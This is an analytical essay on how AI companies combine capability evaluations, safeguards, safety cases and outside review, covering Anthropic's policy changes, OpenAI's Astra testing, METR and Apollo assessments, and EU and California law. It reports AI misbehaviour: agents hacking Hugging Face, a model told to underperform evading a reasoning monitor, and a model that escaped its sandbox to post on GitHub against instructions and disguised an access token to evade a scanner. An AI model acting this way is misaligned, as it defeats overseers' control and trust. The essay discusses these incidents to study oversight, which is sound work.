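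OpenAI also had more reason to test whether its safeguards were necessary, because precautions at the Critical level use a lot of computing power and delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. The company had also paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run.

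### When no safeguard is ready

The second premise was false for ASL-4, Anthropic's next safety level. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not specify the protections for that level. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood that the protections would have to stop state-backed attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely.

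A company that must stop work whenever it can't rule out danger has a strong motive to rule it out. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Such a rule encourages caution when safeguards are practical, but otherwise it can bias the company's assessment of whether its systems are dangerous.

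In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause, and Karnofsky expects this to make honest risk assessment easier. Defenders of the old rule can reply that Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by using outside assessors. They can also point out that Karnofsky himself credits the rule, at the lower level, with defences against jailbreaks that Anthropic would not otherwise have built. But an outside assessor can't create a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, and Karnofsky doubts that one company's pause would persuade others to stop while the evidence remains unclear.

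A company that lacks a suitable safeguard can still investigate further as a precaution. Another of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. Anthropic (2025) had practised by writing a similar report on Opus 4 before its policy required one, and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed that report.

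### Safeguards built for a different harm

Acting as if a model were dangerous helps only if the safeguards match the danger. Anthropic's threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but the new classifiers for Opus 4 initially covered only biological ones. If the model's unproven danger had been in chemistry, the main barrier to misuse would have been its ordinary training to refuse. Anthropic designed the measures to stop long, repeated assistance rather than to hide single facts such as the formula for sarin, because experts had advised that most of the risk came from such assistance. The company had to study how people might make weapons before it could choose a sensible safeguard.

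A filter on users' requests doesn't stop a model from attacking a computer system on its own initiative. Before Astra's release, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this, which implies the agents were running without them. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI used the incident to design a new test with decoy targets. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

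The break-in also complicates the choice between safeguards and testing, because the testing caused the harm. A company may need strong safeguards before it can safely test how well a model can hack.

### Whether testing shrank

Supporters of early safeguards say that adopting them frees evaluators to work on harder questions. Once a company has protected a model against misuse by novices, its staff can stop debating whether the model could help novices and study whether it could help experts.

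OpenAI's later testing partly supports this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the Critical level in biology, three of them new and based on unpublished laboratory data. One requires the model to predict how well newly studied bat coronaviruses enter cells. Astra stayed below the limit on all four. OpenAI retired two older tests, one of them partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test software how many answers were correct. In cybersecurity, it replaced its tests for the High level, where models' scores had become too high to be informative.

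At the High level in biology, however, the testing has become less informative. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating its newest model as High as a precaution. It gave these results for Astra:

| Test | Limit | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
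| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra is trained to refuse dangerous requests as a safeguard, but its refusals also make it look less capable in these tests. OpenAI compensates by counting refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper bound on Astra's score. On hands-on knowledge, Astra is above the limit with this correction and below it without. In 2025, OpenAI avoided the problem on the first two kinds of test by running them on a version of ChatGPT agent without refusal training. It reported scores from such a version of Astra on three of the four Critical tests, but on none of the tests discussed here.

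Blunt tests do little harm to safety while the High safeguards stay on. They do hurt biologists with legitimate questions, because OpenAI can't use such tests to establish that it could relax the safeguards. The company says further laboratory studies may still change its conclusion.

Mistakes would matter more at the Critical level, because there OpenAI relies on its tests to show that Astra lacks the dangerous biological abilities. Those tests could understate a model's abilities if it deliberately did badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the answers it got wrong on purpose. Astra was following instructions, so these results show that it can underperform deliberately, but not that it tends to.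 Still, OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology depends partly on the assumption that it was trying to do well on the tests.

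## How company safety frameworks combine evaluations, safeguards and outside review

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy for investigating its models and dealing with the dangers it finds. METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, compared early versions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three companies generally planned to evaluate models during training and before and after deployment, and to halt development if their safeguards were not good enough. The frameworks have since diverged, mostly on when to halt.

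### What each company requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe Anthropic's evaluations and safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. A new release doesn't need its own Risk Report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks.

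The policy commits Anthropic to few specific safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It describes its other safeguards in each Risk Report, and must then either follow that description or report how it departed from it. This requirement is weaker than a binding commitment to keep the safeguards, although Anthropic says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

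Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors. Both bodies must approve the report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being risky anyway.

About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers compliance, "not substantive outcomes". Military auditors examined the Nimrod's safety case in a similar way and missed the fire risk. The annual check is worth having, but someone else has to examine whether the reasoning in the reports is sound.

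OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has firmer triggers in its High and Critical thresholds. For Critical models, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards (Fortune, 2026). Some safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI might have crossed its own red lines by July, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and OpenAI's leaders decide, supervised by a board committee. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked to delay a model. He added that its requests for more data had delayed other models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. The committee can therefore insist on more data without first deciding that a safeguard is inadequate. Outsiders don't know which models it delayed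 or why.

OpenAI is rewriting these rules, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August. Two weeks after that report, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing thresholds.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to show when a model is approaching one. Internal councils approve the company's response. If a model reaches a level linked to misuse, the company must produce a safety case that the responsible council finds adequate before general release. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels, which give it more warning.

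| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, existing framework | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry required | Regular Risk Reports with evaluations; extra analysis for much more capable models | Tests of whether a model reaches High or Critical; tests of safeguards | Early-warning tests; a safety case at critical levels |
| Safeguards required | At least today's ASL-3 protections for weapons risks; others as described in reports | Adequate safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | Enough to support the safety case |
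| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also board and trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and supervised by a board committee | Internal councils |
| Can safeguards excuse missing inquiry? | No | They can replace a verdict on one threshold, but not all testing | No |
| Can inquiry excuse missing safeguards? | Yes, if it shows low risk, or benefits that justify the risk | Yes, if the model is below High | Yes, if the model is below the critical level |

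None of the three companies may skip its evaluations just because it has a good filter. OpenAI's precautionary designations come closest to allowing this, but the company still tests for the next level of danger, as it did with ChatGPT agent. All three do accept an inability argument, in which evaluations showing that a model can't cause a harm take the place of safeguards against it. Anthropic also allows itself to accept a risk it has measured but not fully controlled if it thinks the benefits are large enough, even though neither the evaluations nor the safeguards have shown that the model is safe.

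### What European and Californian law add

The EU AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that does not sign the code must show that it complies by other means.

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to adopt a safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office on each covered model and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying law.

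California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any part outsiders played in them. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

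SB 53 requires a developer to explain its approach to testing and safeguards, but doesn't prescribe any particular test or safeguard. The developer can't leave evaluations out of its framework, but it largely decides how demanding they are. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. These are mainly process duties. The Code comes closer to an outcome duty because it makes release depend on acceptable risk, although each company proposes its own definition of "acceptable".

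OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that May to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It applies OpenAI's risk assessments to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models that only its staff use. The danger with those internal models is that one gets around the company's oversight. Two months later, OpenAI described a model that had gotten around its oversight.

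### The failures that OpenAI's evaluations missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened after the company began limited, monitored internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture in geometry by Paul Erdős.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest required submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and posted its method on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped when blocked. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants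 had already seen it, and several later records used the method.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them, though they were private. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a code that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It explained this plan in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

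OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, which earlier training had not made it do well.
- It built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and more control over it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

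People who favour runtime safeguards can fairly cite this case, because the evaluations had missed the problem and OpenAI found it by watching the model at work. If the company had trusted its tests and released the model widely, many more people would have been exposed to the problem. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

But the sandbox and the scanner were runtime safeguards too, and the model got around both. Examining what had gone wrong helped most. OpenAI could hardly have built the right monitor before it learned that the model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. The monitored trial served as an inquiry, even though it took place during use.

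The case is therefore better evidence for limiting access at first than for replacing tests with safeguards. Even limited access suits some dangers better than others. The failures here were fairly mild, and the model described what it was doing. OpenAI could close a submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it. It would be too dangerous for a company to discover in this way that its model will help somebody release a virus.

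The replay is also weak evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI didn't say how many replays it ran. Even if it ran 30 and found no serious misses, the new safeguards could still miss almost one serious action in ten, at 95% confidence. The replays also used the same situations that had prompted the repairs, so the safeguards might be worse at catching new kinds of failure. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out, but a monitor that missed it could also miss a similar command that succeeds.

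### Safety cases before training

By September, OpenAI wanted some of this scrutiny to happen before training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for what the company should document before it starts or continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepted that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve.

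The first of the guidelines' three parts covers technical safeguards. In a safety case, the company should explain how it checks its training data and grading for faults that reward bad behaviour, isolates the model, and monitors the run. It should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run should stop automatically. The company then loses training time when an alert goes unanswered, which gives managers a reason to have enough people on duty.

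The second part covers who reviews the case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk separately, and write up both in a "dissent report". The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that might invalidate the case.

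A dissent report is an organised search for defeaters. It should help with confirmation bias, because the author's job is to find weaknesses. However, the author still works for OpenAI and may have colleagues or shares that depend on the run going ahead. Giving each of several leaders a veto is a stronger protection than deciding by majority vote. If three reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one notices it about 94% of the time, but two or more do so only about 65% of the time. The benefit shrinks if all three rely on the same summary.

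The third part concerns incidents. Researchers should run experiments to find which part of training caused serious misbehaviour, give staff regular updates and publish their findings when the investigation ends. OpenAI should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. Every serious safeguard failure would therefore lead to a new investigation, much as one did at the company in July.

These are guidelines for training, so they don't settle what OpenAI needs to show before releasing a model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how its safeguards change from research to public release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating the model. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protections against misuse and large-scale misbehaviour. A model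 needs to pass a review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The order makes sense because a company knows least about a model while it is still training it, so it has to depend on safeguards that work whatever the model turns out to be like. Those safeguards give it time to investigate, and what it learns can justify giving more people access. The first stage is the weak point, because the company has to isolate the model before it has any evaluation results.

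### What METR found at Anthropic

A company that writes its own risk report chooses what to emphasise. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less confident. The company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible.

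The number matters because a doubling is one of Anthropic's thresholds. Version 3.4 treats AI research as dangerously automated if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. At that rate, a year would bring the progress that used to take 23.6 months, just short of the 24-month threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

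In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed about how close the danger was and whether Anthropic's readers could tell how close it was.

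METR also made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's main capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 2.8 (the 95% confidence interval). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Allowing for other uncertainties, it wouldn't have been surprised by an overall figure near 1.3 or 3.

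An interval that wide can't establish whether the company is above or below two. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under version 3.4, it considers this threshold met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds. The new wording makes it easier for a company in doubt to carry on as before. But Anthropic soon said, in an amended securities filing on 10 November, that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

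The policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers models past this threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything except confidential information.

### Limits on what outsiders can publish

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

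Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the evidence. This is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because only someone who had seen both versions of the August report could have pointed out the difference between them. Anthropic also has a serious reason for secrecy, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk that METR was measuring.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would give METR staff access similar to an employee's and would not be able to veto their reports. Earlier arrangements gave companies more control. Companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw at any point. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report, though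 it made no redactions. METR (2025) removed a reference to an unpublished draft from a review at the request of OpenAI, which considered drafts confidential.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues that outside evaluators need to work inside the companies. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators used to receive a model shortly before release, too late to catch problems that arise in training or internal use. They also couldn't see whether the company's monitors covered every copy of the model, or how staff responded to alerts. In engineering terms, they had product evidence about the model but little process evidence about the company. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case made a similar complaint.

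OpenAI began its own programme in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception, which is sensible to check after the failures in July.

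The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which may be as valuable as the access. If one of ten training runs has a serious problem and an assessor can examine only three, chosen at random, she will miss the problem 70% of the time. She can fairly report that she found nothing, but readers will misunderstand her report unless they also know that she didn't examine the other seven runs.

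In September, Sam Altman promised assessors "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. The restriction matters most for problems nobody has thought of yet, because an employee can notice something odd outside their own work and ask about it, while an assessor is limited to the agreed scope.

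### Whether version 3 weakened Anthropic's commitments

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy is weaker than its 2025 policy in one respect. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. In Version 3, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't.

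For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security that would probably have to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers. But its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. The recommendation is a better guide than the plan to what the company thinks safety requires.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy, but it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

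Suppose three companies each impose a 2% chance of disaster. If one stops, at great expense to itself, it removes about a third of the total risk. Stopping is useless or harmful only if it makes the other companies more dangerous, for instance because they take over its customers or stop receiving its research. That may be true, but it is a prediction about competitors, and a company that wants to keep going has an obvious reason to believe it.

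GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, gives the change qualified support. It describes the new reports as valuable but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, it favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep. I find this persuasive as a defence of admitting the problem, but less so as a defence of the promises that replaced the old ones, because Anthropic could have been equally honest and still set a level of risk at which it would stop regardless of what its competitors did.

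Anthropic did retain some conditional commitments. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions or delay development until it can. It may also pause in other circumstances, but doesn't commit to doing so.

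These promises would avoid the race that Anthropic fears if companies can tell what the others are doing. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information. The redactions in METR's report show one reason. Each company hides details that would help rivals build faster, and some of those details would also show how dangerous the company's models are and how well it controls them.
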